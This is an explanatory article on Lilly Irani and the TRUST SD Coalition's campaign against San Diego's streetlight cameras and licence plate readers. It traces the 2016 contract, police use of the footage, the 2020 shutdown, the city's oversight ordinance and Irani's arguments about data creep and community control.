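# Lilly Irani and the campaign against San Diego's smart streetlight cameras

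## What were San Diego's smart streetlights, and how did Lilly Irani come to oppose them?

Lilly Irani teaches communication and science studies at the University of California, San Diego. Since 2019 she has helped to organise a local campaign against cameras on the city's streetlights. San Diego has had two networks of these cameras. The City Council approved the first in 2016 to save energy and count traffic. It grew to roughly 3,000 streetlights, police began using the video, and the city's access to it ended in 2020. In August 2022 the city adopted the TRUST Ordinance, which requires public review and council approval of city surveillance technology. The TRUST SD Coalition, to which Irani belongs, drafted the law. The second network came later and was a police project from the start. It paired 500 cameras with automated licence plate readers (ALPRs), which read passing number plates and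 store them in a searchable database. The council voted 7–0 on 16 November 2026 to end the second network, according to a San Diego Union-Tribune article republished as *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026) by the Partnership for the Advancement of New Americans (PANA), a coalition member that works with refugees.

### What the streetlights recorded

General Electric (GE) built the sensor unit for the first network and named it CityIQ. According to IEEE Spectrum's *San Diego Installs Smart Streetlights to Monitor the Metropolis*, each unit held an Intel Atom processor, half a terabyte of memory, two high-definition video cameras, two acoustic sensors, and instruments for temperature, pressure, humidity, vibration and magnetic fields. The draft contract in the City of San Diego's *Request for Council Action* (2016) specified "No externally visible cameras". GE treated this as a selling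 point. In *From Light To Bright*, an article on the company's website, Watson (2017) wrote that the lights were easy to overlook by design.

Most of the processing happened in the unit on the pole, where software reduced the video to short coded records of cars, pedestrians and parking spaces. The San Diego City Attorney's Office's *Report on Intelligent Cities Street Lights* (2020) gives the example of a red Subaru. The camera might film the car, but the record would show only the vehicle's size, speed and direction, and the time it passed. The unit sent new records to the cloud every five minutes. It kept the video on its own drive for five days, then recorded over it.

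The coded records went to a GE database on Amazon's servers, where anyone with a key from the city's website could query them, according to the City of San Diego's fact sheet *Smart Streetlights* (May 2019). Only police officers authorised by the police chief could get the video. They obtained clips through Genetec, an outside company that retrieved the footage from the pole and logged who had requested it. The city owned the recordings and the coded records, while GE owned whatever it derived from them, such as analyses of traffic patterns.

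Irani and Alexander (2021) wrote in *The Oversight Bloc*, a history of the campaign by two of its organisers, that the footage itself went to the cloud. City documents from 2019 and 2020 consistently contradict this and are probably right. Footage appears to have stayed on the pole until someone with permission requested it. The difference matters less than it might seem, because the draft contract included a service called "Situational Awareness", which let a user with access call up photos and video from a chosen streetlight, from near real time back to the limit of the drive.

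City documents give different accounts of what the microphones did. Slides from September 2019 list "No audio" among the system's limits. Four months later, the City Attorney's Office wrote that the audio recordings measured sound levels and did not capture speech, in a report that also explained who could have access to the recordings. Under either account, the hardware could pick up sound, and the limits came from how the city had set it up. Many of the system's other limits also came from its setup. In the draft contract, GE advertised the unit as "future proof" because the company could send it new analytic software over the air. Irani and Alexander made a similar point when they argued that new uses were only a few software updates away.

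### How the council came to buy them

The proposal came from the city's Environmental Services Department. Its summary for the council described new LED fixtures for about 14,000 lights and electricity savings of $2.4 million a year. Those savings and some rebates would repay a 13-year lease of $30,273,755 from GE's finance arm. The summary did not mention cameras, which appeared further back in the packet, in the technical specification and in a cost sheet with lines for "Gun Shot Detection" and "Surveillance". The ordinance listed public safety as a possible use of the poles, after traffic control and parking.

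The council approved the deal unanimously on 13 December 2016. In 2019, Voice of San Diego, a local news site, reviewed the hearings and found that they had lasted only a few minutes. Members had asked about the interest rate and maintenance, but not about the surveillance line. Two councilmen who voted yes, Scott Sherman and Chris Cate, told the site that they had not known police were using the cameras. Cate did remember the subject coming up at a staff briefing, where he was told that law enforcement could not access the raw video.

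The City Attorney's Office argued in 2020 that the council knew what it was buying, and quoted the ordinance and the contract as evidence. Goodman and Paul (2020), in *San Diego, Street Smarts and Surveillance*, read the same documents and agreed that the surveillance uses had been there from the start, but drew a less flattering conclusion: "No subterfuge, just surrender." The documents show that video was part of the deal, but not that any councilmember understood this, and the interviews suggest that several did not. No rule required the department to point it out.

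On 17 July 2017 the council voted again, this time to approve the $30.2 million retrofit, and staff again talked about energy, leaving out the cameras. In *SD Adds 3,200 Surveillance Cameras Within New Street Light Program*, published the following week by the local paper La Prensa San Diego, the programme's manager insisted that the cameras did not capture video, and a city spokesman then corrected her. Four council offices told the paper that staff had not briefed them about cameras. The report seems to have had little effect at the time. Although the contract vote was in December 2016, some accounts, including Irani (2023), in *Encountering Innovation, Countering Innovation*, date the purchase to 2017, probably because of the second vote.

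Counts of the units also differ, mainly because the plan grew. The 2016 cost sheet priced 3,220 units. ITS International's *San Diego let there be streetlight* reported 3,200 in place by autumn 2019, with another 1,000 to follow, which explains the figure of 4,200 in city documents from that year. Goodman and Paul's figure of "some 4,000" is closer to the planned total than to the number installed.

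### Police find the cameras, and then residents do

In August 2018, homicide detectives investigating a killing in downtown's Gaslamp Quarter noticed a streetlight camera overhead and asked for the footage. Other requests followed. Lieutenant Jeffrey Jordon told Voice of San Diego that from then on he was "hooked". Irani says police began using the cameras in 2017, but the City Attorney's Office, the police department's own case count and news reports from the time all indicate August 2018.

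The police wrote their own rules seven months after the first request. Procedure 3.33, dated 12 March 2019, ruled out facial recognition, zoom lenses and automated license plate readers on the streetlights, banned discriminatory use and required a log. It let the police chief decide who could view the video.

By September 2019 the department had used the system in 164 investigations, according to the City of San Diego's slides, *Smart Streetlights* (2019). These included 35 homicides or attempted homicides and 25 collisions with serious injuries. They also included 11 vandalism cases and one of illegal dumping, which seems inconsistent with the city's assurance in May that police could request video only when investigating serious crimes. Still, some of the results are hard to dismiss. The City Attorney's Office described a murder in the East Village in which streetlight cameras tracked one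 of the killers for ten blocks, until he took off his mask. Footage also cleared a driver whose wife had died in a crash that the driver at fault had blamed on him.

The city held its first public meeting about the cameras on 13 March 2019, at the Malcolm X Library in Southeastern San Diego, as announced in the San Diego Reader's *First public meeting on San Diego's surveillance via streetlight*. This was one day after the date on the police procedure and more than two years after the council's vote. In a press release that May, the City of San Diego (2019) called public safety "a new use" for the sensors and invited residents to a series of forums at libraries and recreation centres. According to Marx's *How San Diego Built a Surveillance Apparatus Under the Guise of "Sustainability"*, most people who heard about the cameras in 2019 did so through the press. The forums mattered because the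 opposition met there.

### Irani, Alexander and the coalition

In July 2019, Khalid Alexander heard from another organiser that the new streetlights had cameras. Alexander is the founder of Pillars of the Community, a San Diego group that campaigns against the criminalisation of poor neighbourhoods. Two weeks later he went to one of the library forums. As he and Irani tell it, the only other people there were the presenters: a police captain, a city staffer and a GE executive. A promotional video called the data "the new bacon", meaning it went with anything.

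Five years earlier, Alexander and Irani write, police had rounded up 33 Black and brown men, who faced sentences of fifty years to life because their names were in CalGang, a police database of alleged gang members. Alexander feared that cameras across the city would make such cases more likely. He did not know the technology well, so he first called the Tech Workers Coalition (TWC), an organisation with a chapter in San Diego. He also called homeless advocates, immigrant rights organisers and police abolitionists, and asked them all to come to the next forum.

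Irani was an organiser with TWC. She had two computer science degrees from Stanford and had worked at Google from 2003 to 2007. The CV in European Forum Alpbach's *Dr. Lilly Irani* lists her job there as user experience designer. At Google she noticed that supposedly automatic work, such as moderating advertisements and tuning search results, depended on outside workers she never met, who rated material through a Google platform. Her doctoral research was about similar workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In 2009 she and Six Silberman built Turkopticon, a website where those workers could warn each other about bad employers.

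After joining UC San Diego in 2013, Irani studied what people in technology mean by "innovation" and whom the word leaves out. Her book *Chasing Innovation* (2019) is about the promotion of entrepreneurship as a path to development in India. In 2023 she wrote that a decade of invitations to policy workshops had not raised the pay of Mechanical Turk workers, and that from 2019 she had put her effort into organising with them instead.

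San Diego's streetlight project closely resembled what Irani studied in her research. City officials were promoting the data to hackers and entrepreneurs as raw material for solving civic problems, and her university had joined in with hackathons, events where teams race to build software prototypes. David Graham, the city official who championed the project, had praised it on GE's website in 2017, saying, "We've created a platform to do things we can't even imagine today."

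The second forum was full. Irani and Alexander give no date for it, but it was probably the public meeting of 10 September 2019, the date on the city's slides. People from refugee groups worried about software that would analyse behaviour near mosques. Homeless advocates expected the city to use the cameras to find and clear encampments, and border activists feared a link to deportation systems. When a police officer said that the cameras did not record private property, a computer engineer from TWC pressed him until he conceded that they did, and that software then masked it. This account comes from two organisers with a stake in the dispute, but the slides are consistent with it. One line reads "Can't view private property", and a few lines later the slides explain that the technology would identify private property and obscure it from officers.

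Irani was most struck by a city staffer's remark that open data would let "civic entrepreneurs" build businesses, such as an app for finding downtown parking. She took this as code for gentrification. She predicted that the city would collect data from residents without their consent and give it to companies that would reshape neighbourhoods for wealthier, whiter people. The staffer had not promised this, but it was city policy to offer the data to any developer who wanted it. Her objection therefore went beyond police access, and stricter police procedures would not have resolved it.

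Within a month, some thirty groups had formed the TRUST SD Coalition (Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology). In September, about 50 people gathered at City Hall to demand a moratorium on the streetlights, according to Security Today's *Activists Protest Rollout of 'Smart Streetlamps' Across San Diego* (2019). That month, Irani (2019) published a commentary in Voice of San Diego arguing that public opinion would not hold the city to account unless citizens organised. She joined the coalition's steering committee.

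A May 2023 membership list in the presentation *Smart Streetlights & Automated License Plate Readers (ALPR)* (Van Dehy, Relaford and Aden, 2023) has 34 groups, including Pillars of the Community, PANA, TWC, the Islamic Center, Black Lives Matter San Diego, a tenants' union and the local Democratic Socialists. Irani and Alexander credit the technology workers with being able to check officials' claims about the equipment. In most disputes of this sort, officials can win by claiming to understand the equipment better than the public does.

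### The idea of an oversight ordinance

Stopping the streetlights would have left the city free to buy something similar the following year, so the coalition also wanted a surveillance oversight ordinance that would cover surveillance technology in general before the city bought it. The American Civil Liberties Union had been promoting a model for such laws, which required an agency to set out a new device's benefits and risks and write rules for its use before acquiring it. The San Diego organisers adapted their ordinance from similar ones already in place in Oakland and Seattle.

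The organisers preferred a general law because rules written for one device might not cover the next. At the second forum, by Irani and Alexander's account, the officer admitted that the civil code provisions covering ALPRs did not apply to the streetlight sensors. The organisers also wanted the law to bind every city department, because the environmental staff, not the police, had brought the cameras to San Diego. Such a law would have required those staff to describe the cameras to the council in 2016, and propose limits on the video, before anyone voted on the lights.

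## How did the coalition get the first cameras switched off?

The TRUST SD Coalition began its campaign in autumn 2019 with three demands. It called for an immediate moratorium on buying, installing and operating the streetlights, because they would otherwise keep recording during the months it would take to write and pass an ordinance. It also demanded legally enforceable rules, made with public participation, for all the surveillance technology the city used, and records showing how the city had used the streetlights so far.

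The member groups had many other grievances, and Irani and Alexander write that keeping to three goals stopped them from splitting over their disagreements. Police abolitionists were working with people who mainly worried about the power of technology companies, and the organisers also had to win over councilmembers of both parties. Binding rules could appeal to all of them because fiscal conservatives saw a check on spending, liberals liked independent review, and radicals wanted enough warning of new equipment to organise against it.

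Organisers soon learned from the records they had demanded that officials had considered making money from the data and had looked into a live video feed for police. Voice of San Diego reported, based on released emails, that officials seem to have considered real-time police access until January 2019, around the time activists began asking questions in public. Another records request showed that the city had paid for streetlights with federal grants meant for projects that benefit low-income neighbourhoods. Councilwoman Vivian Moreno objected to that spending.

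Mayor Kevin Faulconer had championed the programme, so the coalition needed enough council votes to override a veto. It lobbied council members, wrote opinion pieces, held town halls and screened *The Feeling of Being Watched*, a film about government surveillance of Muslims in Chicago. Genevieve Jones-Wright, the coalition's facilitator, told the trade news site Smart Cities Dive (2020) that organisers had worried the subject would seem too highbrow, but that people were "pouring into these forums".

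### What the technology workers contributed

At the second library forum, a computer engineer got a police officer to correct his claim about filming private property. The officer then said that the microphones were disabled, but admitted that police might one day use them to detect gunshots. When someone asked how long the streetlights would keep collecting information, a city staffer said this was "undetermined", and the officer added that "the answer is probably never" to try to reassure the room.

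In November 2019, a technology worker with experience in artificial intelligence contracts read the city's agreement with GE. According to Irani and Alexander, the worker found that the city had signed over ownership of the streetlight data and could access it only by subscribing to GE's servers. An anonymous city staffer called the coalition's findings "insane lies". Irani and Alexander write that the Mayor's Office dismissed the campaign as a handful of activists with hidden agendas who did not understand the technology.

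The coalition's claim that the city had given away "the data" was too broad, at least as the two organisers retell it. The San Diego City Attorney's Office replied in January 2020 that GE owned only its software and its own analyses. But the concern about control was reasonable. Daniel Obodovski, whose group ScaleSD tries to solve city problems with data, thought the programme well-intentioned but told Voice of San Diego that the contract "gave too much power to GE", because developers who wanted to fix a problem in the software had to go to the company.

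During the election campaign, a candidate for city attorney made the more serious allegation that GE was selling personal data. GE and the city denied it. Goodman and Paul note that the contract did let GE use its analyses of the data and make them available to others.

Irani's own technical project was a hackathon with students sympathetic to the coalition. Her research group at UC San Diego, the Feminist Labor Lab, called the results "Slightly Dystopian Demos". It can be hard to see how anonymous counts of pedestrians and cars could hurt anyone, so the team brainstormed harmful uses with coalition members and tried to build them as working apps from the city's public data. In similar work, Cedric Whitney, a visiting scholar at the university, and PhD students tried to find out whether foot traffic could reveal the commercial value of a shopfront or the location of a homeless encampment.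 Irani and Alexander place the hackathon in the middle of the pandemic, but at least part of the work came earlier, since the TRUST Coalition's video *Slightly Dystopian Demo* (2020) dates from 6 February.

Irani had expected the demos to persuade the council that the data were dangerous, but it proved more useful to discover that the data were poor. The coalition tipped off a reporter, and Voice of San Diego published the story on 29 April 2020. Only about a dozen of the more than 3,000 sensors were producing any information on pedestrians. The parking data counted cars entering and leaving an area but did not show which spaces were free, so the parking app that officials had advertised could not be built. Developers with no stated tie to the coalition had run into the same problems. "The parking data is just wrong," said Eric Busboom, director of the San Diego Regional Data Library.

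City staff replied that the technology was new and that they were improving it. They had hired a data scientist and planned to bring five to ten pedestrian and bicycle sensors online each week. They also said they knew of no public app built on the data so far. This weakened the case for the programme, but it also weakened Irani's 2019 warning that companies would use the data to remake neighbourhoods for richer residents, because in 2020 the data were not good enough for anyone to do much with them. In her report of 1 May 2020, *Broken Promises of Civic Innovation*, she emphasised a different argument, that the promised civic benefits had not arrived and the city was left with a system for recording people in public.

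Irani and five co-authors later presented the campaign as a lesson for human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use and design computer systems. *HCI Tactics for Politics from Below* (Whitney, Naval et al., 2021) describes which of the field's skills were useful to community groups that the city had shut out of its decisions. It argues that HCI researchers can help people without power challenge the systems around them, as well as design or redesign products. The hackathon fits this argument well, because trying to build apps that nobody needed was a good way to test the city's claims.

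### The city's case for the cameras

The city's strongest argument was that the video helped to solve serious crimes. On 28 January 2020, the day before a council committee discussed the programme, the San Diego City Attorney's Office published a one-page list for the public, *10 Things You Should Know About Smart Streetlights* (2020). The first item was that footage had helped police solve more than 200 crimes. But the office's longer report, issued the same day, stated that police had requested footage in more than 200 investigations and that the cameras had helped to solve more than 100 crimes.

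Ian Aaron, chief executive of Ubicquia, the Florida company that bought the CityIQ business from GE Current in May 2020, credited the streetlights with helping to solve more than 380 violent crimes. Voice of San Diego checked this against the police log, which listed at least 392 uses of the cameras, some for vandalism and illegal dumping. Investigators had marked 29 per cent of the searches "not helpful", and another 16 per cent had not led to charges or prosecution, though some of those cases were still open. A later count in the San Diego Police Department's *Cases Using Streetlight Footage* is lower than Aaron's and probably more accurate. Detectives had obtained footage 322 times and rated it critical or helpful in 185 cases. That is still a lot of cases, but the coalition's argument did not depend on the cameras being useless.

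### The budget fight of 2020

The programme was also losing money. Erik Caldwell, a deputy chief operating officer for the city, wrote in a memo of 12 February 2020 that staff had overestimated the energy savings by about $800,000 a year. Hargrove, Payton and Jones (2020), who reported the memo for the television station NBC 7, also listed unplanned running costs of more than $1 million a year. Caldwell blamed a "lack of oversight" and staff with "limited technological expertise". The mayor's office promised to renegotiate the contract aggressively.

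Then the pandemic left the city with a deficit of around $300 million. Faulconer proposed deep cuts to libraries, recreation centres, parks and the arts, but asked for $2.1 million for the streetlights, about $1.3 million of it new money. Meanwhile, the Sustainability Department, which ran the programme, was shelving an update of the city's Climate Action Plan and an annual progress report, which would together have cost about $1.2 million, according to Voice of San Diego. Nicole Capretz, whose environmental group had helped to write the climate plan, complained that the city had promoted the streetlights as essential to the plan.

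The coalition worked with the Community Budget Alliance, a progressive group, to get residents to call and email the council. At a hearing in early May, most councilmembers expressed some concern about the cost, and Council President Georgette Gómez called for turning the devices off permanently. Mayor Faulconer made the first large cut, a $1.72 million reduction for the streetlights in his revised budget of 19 May (City of San Diego, 2020). He then proposed a smaller network, costing about $825,000 and funded with money from parking meters, but the council rejected that plan over the summer. Irani and Alexander write that the council "refused to fund the system", which is true but omits the mayor's earlier cut.

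### Protest footage and a network for police alone

In late May and early June, San Diegans joined the Black Lives Matter protests against police violence and racism. Over five days, investigators searched the streetlight camera footage at least 35 times for evidence, mostly of vandalism, looting and objects thrown at vehicles or police. That was nearly a tenth of all searches logged up to that autumn. In one case, police looked for video of a man accused of pointing a laser at a police helicopter, a federal charge that carried up to five years in prison. In another, plainclothes officers had put a woman into an unmarked van after she allegedly swung a cardboard sign at a motorcycle officer. An investigator checked footage from the nearby camera but noted that it did not help.

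Voice of San Diego published the records on 29 June. Police had first told the public they would use the cameras only for very serious crimes. Some of the protest cases were serious, but residents now had a clear example of police using the streetlights to investigate people at a political demonstration.

By then the city's contract was running out, and the Sustainability Department asked Ubicquia to shut everything down to avoid more bills. Aaron replied on 1 July that the company had stopped the traffic and environmental data but would keep the cameras available to police, free of charge. "Clearly these are unprecedented times for law enforcement," he wrote. The offer surprised the department, but Faulconer accepted it, which left the police as the only users of a system the city had bought to save energy and study traffic. His office told Voice of San Diego that police would get video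 only of serious incidents involving bodily harm, at the request of the chief or assistant chief, and that staff would notify the council within 24 hours.

In September, city staff proposed making this arrangement formal by having the police department manage the programme. Irani and Alexander date the attempted handover to May, but Smart Cities Dive reported at the time that it came only days before the shutdown. The two organisers say the coalition found old legal memos suggesting that the mayor's funding plan was probably illegal, and held a press conference about them. It is hard to tell how much this mattered. On 9 September, staff withdrew a proposed four-year contract with Ubicquia just before a council committee was due to discuss it. Faulconer ordered the city's access cut off the same day.

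### Why the mayor gave in

Irani and Alexander give the fullest account of these events and naturally credit organising most, but the dates suggest a more mixed explanation. The May budget cut came before the protests, so protest footage cannot have caused it. High costs, poor data and the pandemic deficit were probably a large part of the reason. The Port of San Diego had already given up on a similar system of 23 sensors for practical reasons. Its staff told Voice of San Diego that they could get traffic counts at least as good by sending people to watch the road.

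The cameras were switched off in September because the council would not approve a new agreement until the city had a surveillance ordinance. That condition was close to the coalition's second demand. NBC 7 San Diego's *Video From Smart Streetlights Goes Dark* included a statement in which the mayor's office gave the same reason, citing "clear feedback" from councilmembers and community leaders. Money was not the obstacle. Ubicquia was by then giving police the video for free, and Goodman and Paul write that the police department was reportedly willing to cover the $7 million cost of running the network for a few years.

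Faulconer accused the council of stalling and pointed out that his staff had proposed a surveillance policy nine months earlier. Wray (2020) explains in *San Diego switches off streetlight sensors pending regulation* that the council had rejected that draft because it wanted a law that covered more technologies and had more force than a policy. The coalition had been lobbying for such a law since 2019. Jesse Marx, who covered the story for Voice of San Diego, had expected public attention to fade after his first reports. At the end of 2020 he credited the activists with keeping attention on the issue and finding councilmembers to take it up.

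Irani argues in *Making “smart” streetlights public* that community organisers succeeded where journalists had failed. The 2017 newspaper story about the cameras changed very little, which supports her view. In 2020, however, the organisers depended on reporters to publish what they found, and some of the most damaging evidence, such as Caldwell's memo, came from inside City Hall. The coalition's main achievement was probably to combine separate complaints about cost, policing and secrecy into a single condition that the council could insist on.

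### The cameras that kept recording

After the order, a spokesman for the mayor told Wray that "no data can be transmitted from the streetlights". This was true, but the cameras were still recording because they shared a power supply with the lamps, and cutting it would have left hundreds of streetlights dark. Staff instead had AT&T disconnect the devices from the network, and Ubicquia removed the city's login credentials. Each unit still stored five days of video, which only Ubicquia could decrypt.

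The city attorney had told the council in November 2019 that the city could stop storing video immediately, most simply by setting the retention time to zero. On 14 September 2020, a manager in the Sustainability Department asked Ubicquia to do that. Aaron refused until the city paid for the previous year's service. The proposed contract had included $771,480 for it. "More [than] happy to help you out once we are paid", he wrote. In an account published in December 2021, Irani and Alexander said the company was still refusing to stop the recording.

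Police could still seek the stored video with a warrant. In late October 2020, police in neighbouring El Cajon were investigating a murder and believed that San Diego's streetlights had filmed useful evidence. Ubicquia offered to download the video if the city reactivated its subscription, but the city would have had to spend money without authorisation. About two days before the footage would have been recorded over, city workers took down several of the devices and handed them over to comply with a search warrant. El Cajon police would not tell Voice of San Diego whether they recovered any video. The district attorney's office confirmed that it had submitted a similar warrant in another case.

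## What does Irani argue about who should control surveillance and data?

San Diego's streetlights kept recording after the city cut off its own access to them. Irani had warned a year earlier that a city could lose control of such a system. Her September 2019 commentary in Voice of San Diego mainly argued against collecting the data in the first place. Her later writing and interviews deal more with who should make decisions about surveillance and data.

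### Data creep

Irani uses the term "data creep", modelled on "mission creep", for collecting data for one purpose and then using it for others. She expects this to happen because storing data costs money, and a company whose users don't pay will look for someone else who will, usually by letting other companies use some of its data. She says she saw this at Google, where private emails were used to target advertisements and Street View led to mapping apps for intelligence agencies.

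Irani also argues that a security breach is always possible, because any large system depends on code written by too many people over too many decades for anyone to check it all. Since nobody can guarantee who will end up with the data, the safest choice is not to collect it.

Events in San Diego fit Irani's prediction better than her explanation. Police use of the footage grew. Captain Jeffrey Jordon of the San Diego Police Department told Police1, a news site for officers, that the department had accessed video 46 times between August 2018 and March 2019, and 205 times by about the start of 2020. Police also came to use the footage for more kinds of crime. The department lists a case of indecent exposure, and explains that a commanding officer could request footage for such crimes because of their impact on a community.

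Nobody was selling the video to cover storage costs. The units recorded over it after five days, and the demand came from detectives investigating crimes near the cameras. The commercial motive is easier to see in July 2020, when Ubicquia offered police free access after the city had stopped paying.

Irani also asked what would stop police from keeping any video they decided was essential. The San Diego City Attorney's Office said publicly in January 2020 that the system erased footage after five days "unless the police are actively investigating a crime". That exception is reasonable, but Irani's objection was that it let the police decide what to keep.

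Goodman and Paul found the surveillance uses in the original contract and doubt that "creep" fully explains them. If they are right, limits on later uses would not have been enough, and someone also needed to read the contract before the council voted.

### When would collection be justified?

Irani does not rule out all data collection. In 2019 she wrote that the data had to be "absolutely necessary", and that a promise to help with homelessness, traffic or safety was not enough. She also wrote that the public had to know about and consent to the collection, that people had to be able to opt out at any time, and that safeguards had to ensure the data did not "just benefit some at the expense of many".

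An ordinary street camera could not meet all of these conditions. A city could perhaps get consent through a public vote. Irani seems to have had something like this in mind, since she wrote of "the people" deciding. Opting out is harder, because a pedestrian can avoid a street camera only by avoiding the street. Necessity is also hard to show when detectives can often find witnesses or a shop's own video.

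A sensor that counted cars and kept no images would leave people little to opt out of. Irani similarly says that designers can build privacy into hardware, for example with a device that detects which city a person is in but not where in the city. The first streetlight network did its counting on the pole, but it also stored the video. A red-light camera photographs only the cars that set it off, so most drivers can avoid being photographed by stopping at the light.

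Irani's conditions go well beyond what the law requires. A state appeal court upheld a murder conviction in a 2019 case that police had solved with streetlight footage. According to the reporter Lyndsay Winkley, the court found that the defendant had no expectation of privacy as he moved about on a downtown street. The ruling doesn't refute Irani's argument, which is about what a city should do, but it means her conditions would have to come from local politics.

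By November 2020, Irani was making her case in more moderate terms. The council had just given its first approval to the oversight ordinance when she spoke to KPBS, the local public broadcaster, in *Electronic Privacy Rights Group Praises San Diego Surveillance Ordinances* (2020). (The machine-made transcript wrongly places her at UCLA.) Asked how she would balance public safety against privacy, she answered that the ordinance would let the city do this case by case and use "the minimum surveillance that is needed to achieve the goal". She said the council could check each year whether a technology had met its expected cost and done what it was supposed to do. If not, the council could change the contract or stop using the technology.

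This test is weaker than the one she set in 2019. Safety is now a legitimate goal, to be achieved with as little surveillance as possible. A city could have hundreds of street cameras under the 2020 test if police made a good enough case for each, but it would have almost none if it applied her 2019 conditions strictly.

This is probably partly because she was speaking for a coalition. "Our coalition is not about saying no to technology," she said in Denver7's *As smart city technology advances, community groups warn of privacy concerns*, adding that it wanted a democratic process. *San Diego's Surveillance Strategies Deserve Their Own Close Monitoring* (Jones-Wright, Alexander and colleagues, 2020), an opinion piece that Irani co-signed, likewise called for "community control of mass surveillance technology". The 2019 conditions are compatible with community control if they are what Irani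 would argue for within a democratic process, but she would then have to accept that the community might vote for cameras that fail them.

### The public-safety objection

The main argument for letting police use the cameras is that they helped to investigate crimes. By January 2020, according to the San Diego City Attorney, these included 44 homicides or attempted homicides, 46 assaults, and 36 robberies and burglaries. For the whole period before the shutdown, Winkley gives totals of 56 homicides or attempted homicides, 55 assaults with a weapon, and 55 robberies or burglaries.

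The police department's case list gives some idea of what the footage added to investigations. In November 2019 a customer shot three employees at a Church's Chicken restaurant, killing Maribel Ibanez. Investigators identified a suspect from the streetlight images and tracked him to Memphis, Tennessee. After a fatal stabbing on Logan Avenue, witnesses would not cooperate, but the cameras supplied images of the suspect and his vehicle. Footage also helped convict a man who had stabbed a homeless woman as she slept on the pavement, although homeless advocates in the coalition had feared that the cameras would be used against the people they worked with.

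The cameras sometimes helped people whom police or other residents had accused. Investigators used footage to refute a woman's sexual assault allegation against a suspect. In another case, the streetlights recorded a sheriff's deputy fatally shooting a man who was running away, and prosecutors used the images to convict the deputy, according to the Union-Tribune article republished by PANA.

The police chose which cases to describe, and nobody has compared them with similar crimes in places without cameras. The department's claim that a murder would "likely still be unsolved" without the footage is a judgement by people who wanted the cameras. Even so, the footage very likely made some difference in the Logan Avenue case.

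Irani did not dispute such cases on KPBS. She replied that public safety was one part of the city's work, that many departments used surveillance technology, and that some devices sold as safety measures made people less safe. She said studies had found that red-light cameras, for example, caused more accidents because drivers who knew about them would "hit the gas" to get through.

Traffic research mostly contradicts this. Cohn, Kakar and colleagues (2020), in *Red light camera interventions for reducing traffic violations and traffic crashes*, reviewed 38 studies, many with weak methods. They found 20 per cent fewer injury crashes and 24 per cent fewer right-angle crashes, but 19 per cent more rear-end crashes. The effect on total crashes was unclear. Hu and Cicchino (2025), in *Impact of automatic emergency braking on the benefits of red-light safety cameras*, combined 35 studies and got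 similar results, with injury crashes down 19 per cent, rear-end crashes up 21 per cent and total crashes down 7 per cent.

She also seems to have had the mechanism backwards. The additional crashes happen when drivers brake suddenly to avoid a fine, according to *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety cameras* (2025), in which IIHS, the insurance industry's road safety institute, summarizes Hu and Cicchino's study.

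The evidence closest to her claim comes from Houston, where voters ended the city's camera programme in 2010. Morel (2020), in *You don't have to put on the red-light cameras*, describes how the economists Justin Gallagher and Paul Fisher compared intersections that had lost their cameras with others that had never had any. Angle collisions rose by about 26 per cent and other collisions fell by 19 per cent, so the total stayed about the same. On this evidence, the cameras had no net benefit but did not make the roads more dangerous.

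Irani's general point is right, though her example is a bad one: a city should check whether a device does what its seller promised. A better example is San Diego's use of plate readers before either streetlight network existed. Voice of San Diego reported that of the 493,000 plates police scanned in 2016, just one was associated with a felony.

### Plate data and what residents know

Those older readers were also Irani's main example of a department losing track of its own data. Police stored the scans in a national database run by a private company, Vigilant Solutions. In April 2018 Voice of San Diego revealed that the department had opened its records to the San Diego sector of Border Patrol and about 600 other agencies, including the police of a small Georgia town and a private group of Missouri police chiefs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had obtained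 the documents behind the story through a records request.

San Diego police first said that only Vigilant could decide who saw the data. But the company's user manual included detailed instructions for restricting access, and the department later conceded that it had the choice. The department stopped sharing the data in August 2018 to comply with a 2017 state law meant to separate local policing from immigration enforcement.

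Irani told the story on KPBS to show that the police did not always understand what their equipment could do, and the record supports her. It is also an example of data creep that did not depend on a profit motive, since the department had allowed the access without realising it could limit it. But the sharing stopped within months of the news report, so outside scrutiny and a state law did eventually end it.

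Many residents already suspected something like this before the news report. Irani treats such suspicions as a form of knowledge in a 2024 conference paper, which is based on two years of taking part in the coalition's work and observing it. Organisers combined research on the streetlights and the companies behind them with their communities' past dealings with San Diego police, the FBI and Border Patrol. They used both to work out the technology's "imagined affordances", the things people could one day do with it. Irani seems to reason that a camera's future uses depend partly on who controls it, and that people who have lived under an institution's scrutiny know something about how that institution behaves.

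The San Diego region has plenty of such history. Pedro Rios, who directs a Quaker organisation's border programme, described some of it in a CalMatters commentary, *For years, the San Diego region has given Border Patrol access to data* (2023). Border Patrol had apparently paid for access to a regional police database since 2006, at a cost of $131,000 in June 2023. Police in neighbouring Chula Vista had shared licence plate data with immigration agencies for years, and their chief admitted she had not known about it.

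At the 2019 forum, border activists feared that streetlight data would be used to deport people, but there is no public evidence that footage from the first network was used in this way. In 2025 LAist, a Los Angeles news site, reported that San Diego police had disclosed sharing data from the newer plate readers with several agencies, including Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Border Patrol. The San Diego Police Department's *Revised Annual Report Automated License Plate Recognition (ALPR)* (2025) states that the department shared data with federal agencies for a few serious cases, such as human trafficking and crimes against children, and that none concerned immigration enforcement. The activists were therefore right that federal agencies would get data, but the use they feared most remains unproven. By 2026 Irani was calling the readers part of "a national data-sharing network".

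Predictions drawn from history can be wrong, and they are hard to disprove because a system's present limits don't rule out future uses. For example, Police1 reported that gang detectives had no access to the first network. Alexander's fear that the cameras would be used in gang prosecutions could still have come true, but only if the department had changed its own rules.

Police chief David Nisleit complained that the drafters of the ordinance had not consulted neighbourhood watch groups. Irani replied that she wanted such groups to take part. If experience counts as evidence, she was right, since victims of crime have experience too. Experience is probably most useful for helping a council work out what to ask. For example, a resident who remembered the Vigilant episode would have known to ask who controlled the sharing settings.

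### Innovation and the safety that residents make

Residents who know things about surveillance that officials miss may also know things about safety. In her 2023 essay, Irani argues that the idea of "innovation" kept San Diego's leaders from noticing what residents knew. She describes innovation policy as favouring engineering students, entrepreneurs, investors and technology firms, and as valuing things that can make a profit or grow to a large scale.

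Block parties where neighbours get to know each other do neither, and nor do violence interruption programmes, in which people mediate conflicts before they turn violent. Irani thinks both produce safety, as do the books and rap videos in which residents pass on what they have learned, but that city policy gives them no value. She complains that in 2023 a new mayor wanted to restart the streetlight cameras while a youth centre and mental health services that Black and brown communities had asked for went unfunded.

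The argument explains the first network well, because officials promoted the streetlights as a platform for entrepreneurs. It explains the second less well, because that was a police project and police justified it by pointing to crime. A mayor with no interest in innovation policy might have wanted it just as much.

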